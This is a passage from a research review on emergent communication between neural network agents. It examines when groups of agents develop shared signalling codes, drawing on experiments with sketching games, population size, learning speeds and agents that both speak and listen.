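The whole movement contains enough information to work out the energy, but observers that saw it did little better than guessing, or worse. They had to discover that energy mattered and that the movement's many other details did not. Training the arms to save energy before they learned to signal raised the median for ten meanings to 56 per cent, but hardly changed it for five. Even observers that received the energy directly did worse as the number of meanings grew. Rare meanings have similar frequencies, so the senders often put them in the wrong order.

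### Signals that resemble what they stand for

Ma and colleagues used a card game to study likeness. A hinter and a guesser each have five cards that both can see, and every card has one of three numbers and one of three letters. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a hint. The obvious hint is the card most like the target.

Most networks did not readily learn to hint with the most similar card. A standard network scored 0.85 with its training partner but 0.27 with strangers, about the same as random play (0.28). Other-Play scored only 0.35 with either. Ma and colleagues then tried a network that processes the features of each possible action together with those of the cards in view, which makes similarity easier to detect. Its average score with strangers was still only 0.37, but the agents had split into two groups. Some always hinted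 with the most similar card and scored 0.77 with one another, while the rest hinted with the least similar card and scored 0.71 with one another. Agents from different groups scored close to zero when paired.

Similarity had narrowed an enormous number of possible codes to two, but the reward did not favour either. People did not have this difficulty. Ten students who played the game with one another scored 0.75, and agents from the "similar" group scored 0.77 when they guessed from the students' hints. Grounding can therefore still leave agents with an arbitrary choice, and they may need something more to choose as people do.

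A drawing has no obvious opposite, so it may be less open to this kind of inversion. In *Learning to Draw* (2021), Mihai and Hare had agents communicate about photographs by sketching, and an agent also trained for visual likeness could play the game with a person. But *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (2021) cites evidence that as people communicate repeatedly, their pictures gradually turn into symbols. In its illustration, Alice simplifies her drawing of a rooster for Bob but keeps the crown. Bob has seen the earlier versions, but a newcomer might not recognise the last one.

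### Sketches between groups that never met

Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, asked whether larger groups would keep their drawings intelligible to outsiders. A sender sees an image and draws 20 straight strokes. The receiver sees the sketch and ten candidate images, one from each class, and must pick the class the sender saw. Their images of that class differ, such as two handwritten sevens, so they cannot succeed by matching pixels. The images come from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles).

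Every agent had its own sending and receiving networks, and any agent in a group could be paired with any other or with itself. The receiver's error signal passed back through the drawing to the sender, so training was not fully decentralised. Kim trained 16 groups of each size separately and stopped training each one when its members communicated successfully 95 per cent of the time for digits or 60 per cent for photographs. The time needed to reach these thresholds grew roughly in proportion to group size.

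The measure of success between strangers is a form of cross-play that Kim calls zero-shot mutual intelligibility. For M groups of N agents, it is

1/(M(M − 1)N²) × Σ P(receiver picks the right image)

where the sum covers every sender and every receiver from a different group. With 16 groups there are 240 pairs, counting each direction separately. Kim estimated each pair's success from a sample of its agents.

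| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 10% |
| Strangers, one agent per group | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| Strangers, largest groups | 89.8% (256 agents) | 46.0% (64 agents) |
| Level at which training stopped | 95% | 60% |

An agent that trains alone draws only for itself, and strangers understand little of its drawings. Drawing therefore does not automatically tie a signal to what both agents can perceive. An agent could use a line in one corner for "three" as easily as it could draw a 3. In large groups, strangers did almost as well as training partners on digits and about three-quarters as well on photographs. The median for digits was 97 per cent, well above the mean, so a minority of group pairs must have done much worse than the rest.

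The trend held when Kim changed the number of strokes, halved the number of candidates, or stopped training at a higher or lower level of success. It also appeared in a test with eight groups and photographs of faces, in which the sender and receiver saw the same picture. Making the networks more than four times larger without adding agents had no consistent effect, so the gain did not come from extra capacity.

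Groups with many senders and one receiver, or one sender and many receivers, gained far less. When there is only one receiver, its quirks can become the group's convention because every sender has to satisfy it. When there is only one sender, all the receivers can adapt to its habits. Kim concludes that agents need variety both in the drawings they read and in the receivers they draw for.

### Less uniform groups, better understood by outsiders

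Kim's results raise doubts about the view that a group should signal as uniformly as possible, because outsiders best understood the groups whose members' sketches differed most from one another. Kim measured how much two agents' sketches of the same image differed, pixel by pixel, and how much two receivers' choices differed. As groups grew, both kinds of variation rose within them, while variation between groups fell. In the largest groups, members differed from one another almost as much as they differed from strangers.

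Lo and colleagues would call that a fall in consistency within the group, which should make coordination harder under their hypothesis. The study can't test that part of the hypothesis, because Kim stopped training every group at the same level of success. It does show that uniformity within a group is a poor predictor of how well outsiders will understand it, since a lone agent is perfectly consistent with itself but nearly unintelligible to other agents.

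The conflict is smaller than it appears. Agents from different groups drew more alike and understood each other better as their groups grew, which supporters of shared codes would expect. Comparing drawings pixel by pixel can also exaggerate the differences between codes. Two sevens drawn in slightly different positions share few pixels, but any receiver that recognises a seven will understand both. Large groups may have developed one code that allows variation, rather than many separate codes.

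Kim attributes the convergence to the sketches' likeness to the images. To measure this likeness, Kim trained separate senders, without any receiver, to draw sketches that resembled the images as closely as possible, then compared the agents' sketches with these reference sketches. The larger the group, the closer its sketches were to the reference sketches. Agents whose sketches were closer also had more success with strangers. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 in absolute value, depending on the images and the measure of likeness.

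The correlations pool agents from groups of every size. Likeness and success both rise with group size, so they would be correlated even if likeness contributed nothing to success. Comparing agents from groups of equal size would be a better test. Training a small group with an added reward for likeness would be better still, because it would show whether likeness helps without a large population.

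It is also unclear whose perception the sketches are tied to. Even the largest groups' sketches look highly abstract to people. All the agents had the same network design and learned from the same images, and the reference sketches came from the same kind of sender. The groups may have converged on features that these networks pick up easily. Strangers with a different design might understand the sketches less well, but Kim did not test any.

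The study covers one kind of signal and small, simple images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Most importantly, it lacks a comparison with arbitrary symbols at the same scale, which would separate the effect of large groups from that of drawing. Kim notes that earlier work with symbols found diminishing returns from larger groups, but that work did not use the study's test. The relabelling argument implies that if symbols are interchangeable and the networks treat them alike, a group of 256 is no more likely than a single agent to choose the same code as another group, and success between strangers should stay at one in ten.

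## Does a shared code make learning easier?

Agents that train together have time to learn each other's codes, whatever those codes are. Lo and colleagues argue that they learn faster when there is only one code to learn. A simple count supports the argument, but whether it holds depends on what a receiver knows about the sender and on how the receiver's network processes messages.

### Counting what there is to learn

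Suppose each of N agents has its own idiolect with K signals. Every agent has to learn what K signals mean for each of the other N − 1 agents, so the group as a whole has to learn

N(N − 1)K

readings. With a shared code, each agent learns only K readings, and the group learns NK. For ten agents with four signals each, that is 360 readings against 40. The ratio between the two totals is N − 1, so a pair saves nothing by agreeing.

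The count assumes that receivers know who sent each message. A receiver that doesn't know has to read everyone by the same rule, so it has only K readings to learn whether or not the senders agree. But there may be no single rule that fits them all. If six senders use 0 for north and 1 for south, and four equally active senders do the opposite, the receiver can do no better than follow the majority, and it will be wrong 40 per cent of the time however long it trains.

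A receiver that knows who is speaking can learn every idiolect, so idiolects slow its learning but do not reduce its final success. Lo and colleagues' agents know who is speaking, but their networks have separate weights for each neighbour's messages. An agent may therefore have (N − 1)K readings to learn even if all its neighbours use the same code.

| The receiver | Readings to learn, idiolects | Readings to learn, shared code | Can idiolects reach full success? |
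|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know who is speaking | K | K | Not if they conflict |
| Knows, and learns each sender separately | (N − 1)K | (N − 1)K | Yes |
| Knows, and can apply what it learned from one sender to another | (N − 1)K | K | Yes |

The full saving appears only in the last row. Even there, learning more readings need not take proportionally more time. If an agent hears from one partner per round, then in a group of ten it gets only a ninth of its practice with each partner, and learning nine idiolects could take about nine times as long. If all agents broadcast at every step, the agent gets an example of every partner's code each time and can learn them in parallel.

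CACL's agents learned faster than those trained by other methods, but CACL also changed what the messages conveyed. Its lead was largest with three agents, where a shared code should save the least learning.

### Why the first signals are the hardest

The count leaves out how codes form. Senders have no codes at the start of training, so an agent can't simply learn to read them. Neither sender nor receiver gains anything from the channel until the other uses it well, which researchers call the joint exploration problem.

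In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out that agents can get stuck with a sender that sends random symbols and a receiver that ignores them. In some tasks, a slight improvement by either agent doesn't get them out.

For example, suppose the goal lies to the north 70 per cent of the time, so a receiver with no information should always go north. The sender begins to favour 0 for north and 1 for south, and picks the right signal with probability q. After a 1, south is more likely than north only if

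0.3q > 0.7(1 − q)

which means q > 0.7. Until the sender is right more than 70 per cent of the time, the receiver does best to ignore it. And while the receiver ignores it, the sender earns nothing by becoming more accurate. Training procedures often make this worse by rewarding some randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the sender back towards random symbols.

Eccles and colleagues added a training incentive for each side. The sender's incentive is to send varied messages overall but fairly predictable ones in any given situation. Its loss is

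L = −λ H(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

where H(m) is the entropy of the sender's messages overall, H(m | x) is their entropy given what the sender has experienced, x, and λ is a weight. H_target is usually half the maximum entropy. Aiming for no randomness at all led to poor solutions. The receiver's incentive is the one on which Lo and colleagues later based their positive-listening baseline.

In the first test, a sender saw a handwritten digit and chose one of 20 messages. A receiver saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two. Without communication, the receiver could only guess the sender's digit and would be right one time in ten. In the second test, Treasure Hunt, there was treasure at the end of one of four tunnels. One agent could find it but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for it. The table shows the share of 50 training runs in which the agents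 learned to communicate usefully.

| Training | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0% | 28% |
| Plus the receiver's incentive | 88% | 64% |
| Plus the sender's incentive | 98% | 84% |
| Plus both | 100% | 94% |

The order of events during training supports the explanation. Eccles and colleagues tracked how much each agent could gain by using the channel better while its partner stayed the same. The sender's potential gain rose before the receiver's when only the receiver had an incentive, and the order was reversed when only the sender had one. In each case, the incentivized agent's early effort gave its partner something to learn from.

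The incentives get communication started but don't ensure a good code. In a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others.

The experiments also concern only matching, because each had two agents in fixed roles. With several senders, each could satisfy the sender's incentive with its own idiolect. The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between matching and signaling alike. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023), which extends the sender's incentive to real-valued messages, describes the failure as agents disregarding the channel instead of learning a "shared language". But a sender and receiver can learn to use the channel without ever sending by the same rule.

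### The same channel with a scripted and a learned sender

Chauhan and Bera tested whether such failures come from the channel or from the difficulty of finding a code. In each of their simulated tasks, one agent sees the value of a variable, which can be any of four, and the other has to act on that value without seeing it. A scripted sender sends a fixed symbol for each value, while a learned sender has to develop its own code. Both senders choose from four symbols, or 2 bits per decision.

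An earlier comparison did not match the channels. According to Chauhan and Bera, its learned sender had 1 bit per step while its engineered sender transmitted a list of continuous numbers, so the learned sender's channel may have been too narrow. They also count the symbols available to a sender rather than those it uses, because a sender stuck on one symbol would otherwise appear to have a narrower channel.

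The three tasks differ in how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other. In the first, the search described earlier, the aerial observer and the ground vehicle have no physical contact. In the second, two robot arms lift a bar and carry it to a target that only one of them can see. The other arm gets no information about its partner's hand or the bar's position. In the third, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so each can feel where the other is going. The table gives average success rates over 25 training runs.

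| Task | Scripted sender | Learned sender | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer and vehicle | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Two arms and a bar | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Two humanoids and a box | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The zero in the first row is misleading because the vehicle had learned to stand still. A hand-written controller that drove to one sector without messages found the goal 24 per cent of the time. In the third row, messages were unnecessary.

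On the arms, the learned sender did not do significantly better than silence (p = 0.40), although the scripted sender showed that four symbols were enough. RIAL, a method of Foerster and colleagues that trains messages by reward alone, reached 0.691, significantly better than silence but still far below the scripted sender. The learning method was therefore not the only cause of the failure. Chauhan and Bera tried the incentives of Eccles and colleagues only on the observer and vehicle, where plain training already worked, so it is unclear whether those incentives would help the arms.

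To find out where learning failed, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from agents that had trained with the scripted sender. The receiver had already learned to interpret messages, but the sender had never learned to produce them. Average success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Compared with the corresponding runs from scratch, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same. The gap to the scripted sender was no longer statistically significant.

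Chauhan and Bera conclude that the channel can carry a useful code and that the code persists through further training, so the difficulty must be in discovering it. This fits the joint exploration account well, but they name two confounds that inflate the improvement. The new runs started with both agents' movement skills and the network that estimates future reward. They also added 15 million training steps to the 15 million that had produced the starting agents.

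The inherited movement skills are a serious confound. Runs with the learned sender fell into two clusters, one much more successful than the other, but so did runs without messages. Some runs may therefore have failed because the agents could not carry the bar. Starting the learned sender from a silent pair that had trained for 15 million steps would give it movement skills and extra training time but no trained listener.

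Extra time alone could also matter. The learned sender typically used only one symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps, and a channel that seemed to have failed early on could work well by 13 million. Chauhan and Bera didn't test from-scratch runs longer than 15 million steps.

The warm start tests matching between one sender and one receiver, so it cannot show whether several senders benefit from sharing a code, though it suggests how they might. If a receiver interprets everyone's signals by the same rule, then once it has learned the code from one sender, it can understand every other sender that uses that code. A new sender with its own code would start with a receiver that doesn't yet understand it.

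### Practising alone before meeting a partner

Another way to avoid the joint exploration problem is to let one agent play both roles first. In *VQEL* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an agent looks at an object, describes it with four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and then uses its own description to pick the object out of a set. Because the message stays inside one agent, the error signal can pass from the reading part back to the sending part, whereas a sender with a partner has to learn from reward alone.

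Inside the agent, each symbol is a list of numbers from a fixed-size codebook. The agent reads these lists directly when it practises alone, but when it plays with a partner it sends only the symbols' index numbers, and the receiver has to learn what they mean.

Samiei and colleagues trained every version for a total of 100 passes through the training data. The versions that practised alone did so for the first 50 passes. In testing, the receiver chose from 100 candidates.

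| Training | Abstract objects | Coloured shapes | Black-and-white shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a partner throughout | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Sender practises alone first | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Both practise alone first | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Receiver practises alone first | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

A sender that had practised alone did better on all four sets, but most of the gain was on the abstract objects. Agents trained by reward without a codebook scored 0.51 on those objects and 0.93 on faces, so the method wasn't always better than this simpler alternative.

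These results show that a receiver can learn to read an established idiolect quite easily. In one version, Samiei and colleagues froze the sender after it had practised alone, so the receiver had to learn a code it had not helped shape. These pairs scored between 0.85 and 0.92, at most two points below pairs whose sender kept learning. When both agents practised alone, they started from different random seeds to encourage different codes. They still did at least as well as untrained pairs on every set, so early disagreement did no visible lasting harm.

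The receiver's results seem to contradict the warm start of Chauhan and Bera. A receiver that had practised alone gave little help to a new sender, and on faces it was a serious handicap. Samiei and colleagues explain that the sender still had to learn a codebook from scratch, and the receiver's own codebook did not help with this. The size of the search may also matter, since Chauhan and Bera's sender had only four symbols to try, while Samiei and colleagues' sender had 10,000 possible messages, each made of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten.

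Samiei and colleagues say that agents that had both practised alone converged on a shared language. Their results show that the agents matched successfully, but not that both came to use the same sending rule. When the agents played together, one always sent and the other always received, and the researchers did not compare what the two would send for the same object.

### One network for every agent

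Parameter sharing is more directly relevant, because it largely imposes a shared code from the start. Foerster and colleagues compared training with and without parameter sharing.

Their first task was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, the warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light. The prisoner can switch the light on or off for the next visitor to see, or announce that everyone has visited the room. The group wins if the announcement is true and loses if it is false.

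With three prisoners, all the methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, but parameter sharing made learning faster. With four, DIAL with a shared network did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that didn't communicate. Foerster and colleagues take the RIAL result as a sign of how hard it is for agents to learn the same protocol independently.

A shared code is likely to help in the riddle because the light does not show who last touched the switch. If one prisoner leaves the light on to mean "two have been here" and another leaves it off to mean the same, the next visitor cannot tell which code applies.

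Parameter sharing also changes how much each network learns from an episode. The game with four prisoners lasts up to ten days. A shared network can learn from every visit to the room, while a separate network learns from only a quarter of them on average. Sharing also reduces the total number of parameters to train, which Foerster and colleagues give as a reason for faster learning. Their agents without communication shared a network, so RIAL with separate networks had a disadvantage unrelated to signalling when it failed to beat them.

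Foerster and colleagues' other tasks suggest that these side effects matter. In two games, a pair of agents looked at handwritten digits and exchanged messages about them. Parameter sharing was again crucial for reaching the best code. But each agent had only one partner to read, so by the count, using the same code should not have made learning easier. The benefit must have come from something else, most likely the pooled experience. The comparison therefore shows that training one network is easier than training several, but not that separate networks would learn faster if they used the same code. Giving the separate networks proportionally more episodes would at least remove the difference in experience.

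### How training grows with the group

If agents in a group of N meet one partner at a time and learn a separate idiolect for each, the count implies that the number of games each agent needs should grow roughly in proportion to N − 1. With a shared code, that number should stay about the same as the group grows, unless reaching agreement takes extra time.

Graesser and colleagues measured this in a captioning game played by groups of two to ten agents. Each agent needed about 60,000 to 65,000 games before the first pair in its group reached 70 per cent success, and about 150,000 to 200,000 before the average over all pairs reached 75 per cent. Neither figure depended on group size. In a group of ten, each agent had played only about 17,000 to 22,000 games with any one partner by the time the average reached 75 per cent, so most of what it learned from one partner must have helped with the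 others.

This is what the count predicts for a shared code, which the groups of three or more did develop. Agreeing on a code also didn't noticeably slow learning. It could have, because larger groups take longer to converge in the naming game, a simpler model in which agents agree on what to call things. But the experiment has no large group with idiolects for comparison. Only the pairs had idiolects, and they learned at about the same rate as the groups that shared a code.

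Kim found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Total training grew in proportion to group size, so the amount of training per agent stayed roughly constant. Because the number of possible sender-receiver pairs grew with the square of group size, each pair in a group of 256 got only about 1/256 as much practice as a lone agent got with itself.

Kim argues that the total would have grown faster than it did if the agents had learned separate conventions for each partner, so they must have learned something that worked with all of them. The conclusion is reasonable, but the agents had little opportunity to learn separate conventions. Senders did not know who would see their sketches, and receivers got only the sketch and the candidate images, so they could recognise a sender's idiolect only from the drawing style.

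The stopping rule may also have made the growth look more regular than it was. Kim decided when a group had reached its target by averaging accuracy over a recent period, and lengthened this period in proportion to group size. This adds some linear growth by design, though it couldn't hide growth that followed the number of pairs.

Kim's groups with one receiver and many senders, or one sender and many receivers, also needed training in proportion to their size. This is weak evidence for or against separate conventions, because the number of pairs in these groups grows only linearly with size, and each added agent is an untrained network that needs some practice of its own.

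The constant amount of training per agent also doesn't show that uniform signalling makes learning easy. Members' sketches became less alike as Kim's groups grew, but each agent needed no more training. Receivers can evidently cope with some variation as long as experience with one sender helps them understand the next. Giving each sender its own fixed scrambling, as suggested earlier for CACL, would be a better test if researchers also varied the group size, N. The training needed per agent should then rise with N for scrambled senders and stay flat for senders that share a code.

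## What makes a group settle on one code?

Researchers disagree about why some groups develop a shared code and others don't. Possible causes include the number of agents, the differences between them, and who communicates with whom. Going from two agents to three has a large effect, because the third agent has to interpret signals from both of the others. Adding more agents beyond three has had a much smaller effect than researchers expected from experiments with people.

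### Larger groups of people and of networks

The expectation comes largely from a 2019 experiment by Limor Raviv and colleagues. According to Rita and colleagues, the researchers divided 150 people into groups of different sizes to play a signalling game. The larger groups developed simpler and more systematic languages. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) describes groups of four to eight people who took turns as speakers and listeners.

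A systematic language gives similar names to similar things, but its speakers don't necessarily agree on those names. Agreement should be harder in a large community. *The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* points out that information takes longer to reach everyone, each person adds some variation, and people more often deal with strangers. A systematic language may help because people can work out words they have never heard.

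The evidence from existing languages is mixed. Rita and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,000 languages in which larger communities tended to have simpler grammars. But Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023) concluded, in the words of their title, that *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*.

Rita and colleagues tested the effect of size with neural networks, using the game in which a listener reconstructs an object's four attributes. Each population had between 2 and 20 speakers and the same number of listeners. All agents learned at the same rate, and every speaker was equally likely to play with every listener. Speakers agreed to a high degree, but no more in large populations than in small ones. The rank correlation between population size and synchronisation was −0.44, although the decline was slight. (A rank correlation measures how regularly a score falls,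 not how far.)

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) used larger datasets, harder tasks and larger populations. It measured how well the codes handled new inputs and noise, and how easily agents could learn from them in other tasks. Galke and colleagues report that larger populations had no systematic advantage in handling new inputs or in ease of learning. These measures assess a code's quality, so they don't show whether the agents agreed more.

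### Why numbers alone add little pressure

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, explain why adding agents may change so little. In the usual set-up, some agents only send and others only receive, and each receiver learns to read every sender it meets. Let πᵢ(m|x) be the probability that sender i sends message m for object x, and let p(x) be how often x comes up. A receiver that has learned as well as possible, but doesn't know who sent a message, assigns object x the probability

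ρ(x|m) = p(x) Σᵢ πᵢ(m|x) / Σ_y p(y) Σᵢ πᵢ(m|y)

This is Bayes' rule applied to the average sender. When every receiver does this, the form of the senders' joint objective doesn't depend on the number of senders. Each message has to refer to one object, whoever sends it. Two senders can use different messages for the same object, as long as neither uses the other's message for something else.

Such clashes are unlikely when there are many possible messages. In one of their tasks, Michel and colleagues used 10,000 objects and messages of up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about 10¹³ messages. If 20 senders chose their messages at random, the chance of any clash would be about 1 in 500, so they could all keep their idiolects with almost no disadvantage. Real networks do not choose at random, and the speakers in Rita and colleagues' study agreed far more than untrained ones,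 which scored 0.09 on synchronisation. But the reward doesn't require speakers to agree.

Michel and colleagues therefore changed the training to stop receivers from adapting to every sender. They paired each sender with one receiver as a single agent, and trained that receiver only on its own sender's messages. Other agents' receivers still helped determine the sender's reward. A sender with an unusual code then had to change it, because those receivers could not learn to read it.

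They tested this on 20 agents in a ring, each trained with its two neighbours. The table shows how similar different agents' messages were, measured by edit distance as in the synchronisation score.

| Agents compared | Photographs, usual training | Photographs, restricted receivers | Lists of attributes, usual training | Lists of attributes, restricted receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
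| Agents that never trained together | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

With the usual training, neighbours understood each other at least 97 per cent of the time, though their messages had a similarity of only 0.28. Restricting the receivers made messages more similar, both between neighbours and between agents further apart, but a similarity of 0.40 is still far from identical. Michel and colleagues found that larger populations developed more compositional codes with restricted receivers, so population size can matter when receivers can't simply learn everyone's idiolect.

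### Fast speakers and slow listeners

Rita and colleagues suspected that their populations were too uniform because the agents, unlike people, had all learned at the same speed. They varied an agent's speed by changing the probability that it would update its network after a game.

The first experiment used two speakers and two listeners. When the speakers learned much faster than the listeners, they agreed almost perfectly, and each used nearly the same message for a given object every time. When the listeners learned faster, the speakers agreed poorly. Agreement between speakers had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ratio of speaker to listener learning speed. Changing everyone's learning speed together had no significant effect.

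Suppose a single slow-learning listener takes message a to mean north with probability 0.6 and message b to mean north with probability 0.3. A fast-learning speaker has time to discover that a works better for north before the listener changes. Any other fast speaker that plays with this listener will discover the same thing, so both end up sending a for north.

A listener that learns quickly removes this pressure. If one speaker sends b for north, the listener soon learns to read it, so the speaker has no reason to switch. Many codes can then survive, including some very odd ones.

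Rita and colleagues next gave every agent its own learning speed, drawn from a wide distribution. A typical agent learned from about 37 per cent of its games, and roughly one in six learned from fewer than 14 per cent. This time, synchronisation increased with population size, from a low level with 2 speakers to nearly perfect with 20 (rank correlation 0.55). It also varied less between runs, as its standard deviation fell to about a tenth. A narrower distribution of speeds weakened the effect.

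The proposed explanation is that a large population is more likely to contain extreme agents, especially very slow listeners, which force the speakers to settle on something those listeners can learn. The small mixed populations also had more room to improve. With only two speakers and two listeners, a random draw can easily produce slow speakers and fast listeners, the worst combination for agreement, so part of the gain may come from avoiding such draws.

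More importantly, no mixed population did better than the best population of two speakers and two listeners whose learning speeds the researchers had chosen deliberately. A designer who wants agreement could therefore make speakers learn faster than listeners, without adding agents or making them more varied.

Learning speed may also explain the effects of other differences between agents. Giving speakers larger networks than listeners increased agreement too, though less strongly (a rank correlation of 0.49). Larger networks learned faster, so Rita and colleagues suspect that network size affected agreement partly through learning speed. Changing the ratio of speakers to listeners also had a strong effect, probably for a similar reason. When listeners outnumber speakers, each speaker plays more games than each listener and so gets more practice.

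### Agents that both speak and listen

In all the neural populations that Rita and colleagues studied, speakers never had to interpret messages. People both speak and listen, and two recent studies suggest that taking both roles matters more than population size in getting a group to settle on one code.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested this in their foraging game, where each agent sees the value of only one of two items and the pair has to pick up the more valuable one. They compared pairs that trained only with each other, pairs in which each agent also trained with itself, and groups of three.

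| Training | Similarity of messages | Success with training partners | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, with each other only | 0.22 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, with each other and themselves | 0.60 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents, with one another only | 0.53 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

The first pairs' similarity of 0.22 is no better than chance. Each agent had its own idiolect and could not understand a copy of itself. Clashing movements are unlikely to have caused this failure, because the agents in groups of three had never practised with copies either and still did well with them.

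Training an agent with itself worked as well as adding a third agent. This fits the earlier argument about odd cycles, because an agent that plays with itself forms a cycle of length one. Its reading rule has to fit both its own sending rule and its partner's.

When agents trained only with one another, the similarity of their messages rose sharply between groups of two and groups of three, then levelled off in groups of up to 15. Agents that also trained with themselves had similar messages at every group size.

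Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues offer a proof that three successful agents must have similar codes, but it shows only that agent 2's similarity to agent 1 is no lower than a certain minimum. That minimum is the lowest similarity to agent 1 among all the partners that would succeed with agent 3. Agent 2 is one of those partners, so the result is true by definition. The minimum could be very low if agent 3 can read several codes.

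*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that both speak and listen with agents that only speak or only listen. In each game, the speaker and listener see the same scene of up to ten images. The speaker sends one of 100 symbols, and the listener has to point to the right image. Each agent has its own networks and learns after every game. Agents that take both roles use the same networks for sending and reading, so anything they learn as listeners affects what they later send.

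Most of these agents also learn by imitation. After a game, the listener becomes more likely to send the speaker's symbol when it describes the same scene.

The researchers measured agreement by conventionality, the probability that two randomly chosen agents send the same symbol for the same scene. If u_w of the N agents send symbol w, the score for that scene is

Σ_w u_w(u_w − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For example, if eight of ten agents send one symbol and the other two send another, the score is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/90, or 64 per cent.

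The table shows results for groups of ten after 2 million games with photographs of faces.

| Roles | Imitation | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Both | No | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Fixed | Yes | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| Fixed | No | 88.5% | 13.8% |

Taking both roles raised conventionality by more than 50 points with or without imitation, while imitation added between 5 and 14. The difference remained when Toquebiau and colleagues trained both kinds of group until they succeeded 95 per cent of the time, so it was not just a result of the fixed-role agents learning less. At that level, conventionality was 74 per cent for agents that took both roles and 16 per cent for agents in fixed roles. The fixed-role agents needed about 20 million games to reach that success rate, compared with 500,000 for the others.

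These fixed-role speakers agreed much less than those of Rita and colleagues. One reason may be that conventionality doesn't count partial similarity between messages. Learning speed may be another reason. Listeners in this game learned from every round and found out the right answer after a failure, but speakers learned only from successes. This resembles the mix of slow speakers and fast listeners that Rita and colleagues found to be bad for agreement.

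The number of available symbols mattered too. Fixed-role groups had a conventionality of 81 per cent with ten symbols, 18 per cent with 100 and 6 per cent with 500. Michel and colleagues' argument predicts this, because speakers with plenty of symbols can avoid clashes without agreeing. Agents that took both roles stayed above 81 per cent with anywhere from 35 to 500 symbols available, and regularly used only 31 to 35 of them.

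### From ten agents to a thousand

Toquebiau and colleagues also trained much larger groups, using scenes with two images. Every agent took both roles and played about 100,000 games.

| Agents | Success | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Agents in the largest group met each partner only about 100 times on average, compared with about 11,000 times in the smallest. Agreement evidently doesn't require any two agents to meet often. But it didn't increase with group size, as it should have if having more agents caused agreement.

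The test was quite easy, because a listener that guessed would be right half the time. In a longer run with ten agents, about four symbols made up 95 per cent of what the agents sent. Four equally common symbols would match by chance a quarter of the time, so chance does not explain the agreement, but the agents had few symbols to agree on. It is less certain that a thousand agents could agree on a code for a task that needs many more symbols.

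How often agents changed partners also mattered. Most studies have two agents play a batch of games together before they learn from it. With 100 agents and the photographs of faces, Toquebiau and colleagues found that larger batches lowered success and conventionality. In a variant where two agents still played many games in a row but learned after each one, success also fell as the number of consecutive games grew. The researchers suggest that long runs with one partner encourage agents to specialise in that partner.

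They then tested whether a newcomer learns a more conventional code faster. They trained groups of 100 agents to describe colours, with different weights on imitation, until each group succeeded 95 per cent of the time. A new agent joined as a listener. It needed about 10,000 games to reach 95 per cent success when the group had learned without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when imitation had full weight.

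This supports the claim that a shared code makes learning easier, but the more conventional groups also used fewer symbols. In groups of ten playing the same colour game, agents with imitation used about 9 symbols for 95 per cent of their messages, while agents without it used about 21. A listener with half as many symbols to learn should learn faster, even if the speakers agree no more closely. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing groups that use the same number of symbols but differ in how much they agree.

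### When two groups meet

The experiments described so far started with untrained agents. Graesser and colleagues studied what happens when groups that already have a code come into contact. They trained two groups of ten agents separately on their captioning game, where random guessing succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. They then linked some agents in one group to agents in the other and continued training.

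In one series, agents played twice as many games across groups as within them, and only the number of links varied. The success rates below are averages over all pairs of agents from different groups, linked or not. The middle column shows the expected share of agents with no link to the other group, calculated from the set-up.

| Share of possible links | Agents with no link (expected) | Success between groups |
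|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 42% |
| 15% | 20% | 51% |
| 20% | 11% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 75% | Almost none | 66% |

Total contact between the groups was the same in every row, so the improvement came from spreading it over more agents. The improvement stopped once about nine in ten agents had a link, even though most pairs from different groups had still never played together. The linked agents learned the common code first, and the others picked it up from members of their own group.

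Success also rose with more contact between groups. With a fifth of the possible links, success was 66 per cent when two-thirds of games were between groups and 52 per cent when one-third were.

Graesser and colleagues tested whose code survived contact between groups by pairing copies of agents saved before the contact with agents from afterwards. When one group was clearly larger, its old code still worked almost perfectly, while the smaller group's old code did no better than guessing.

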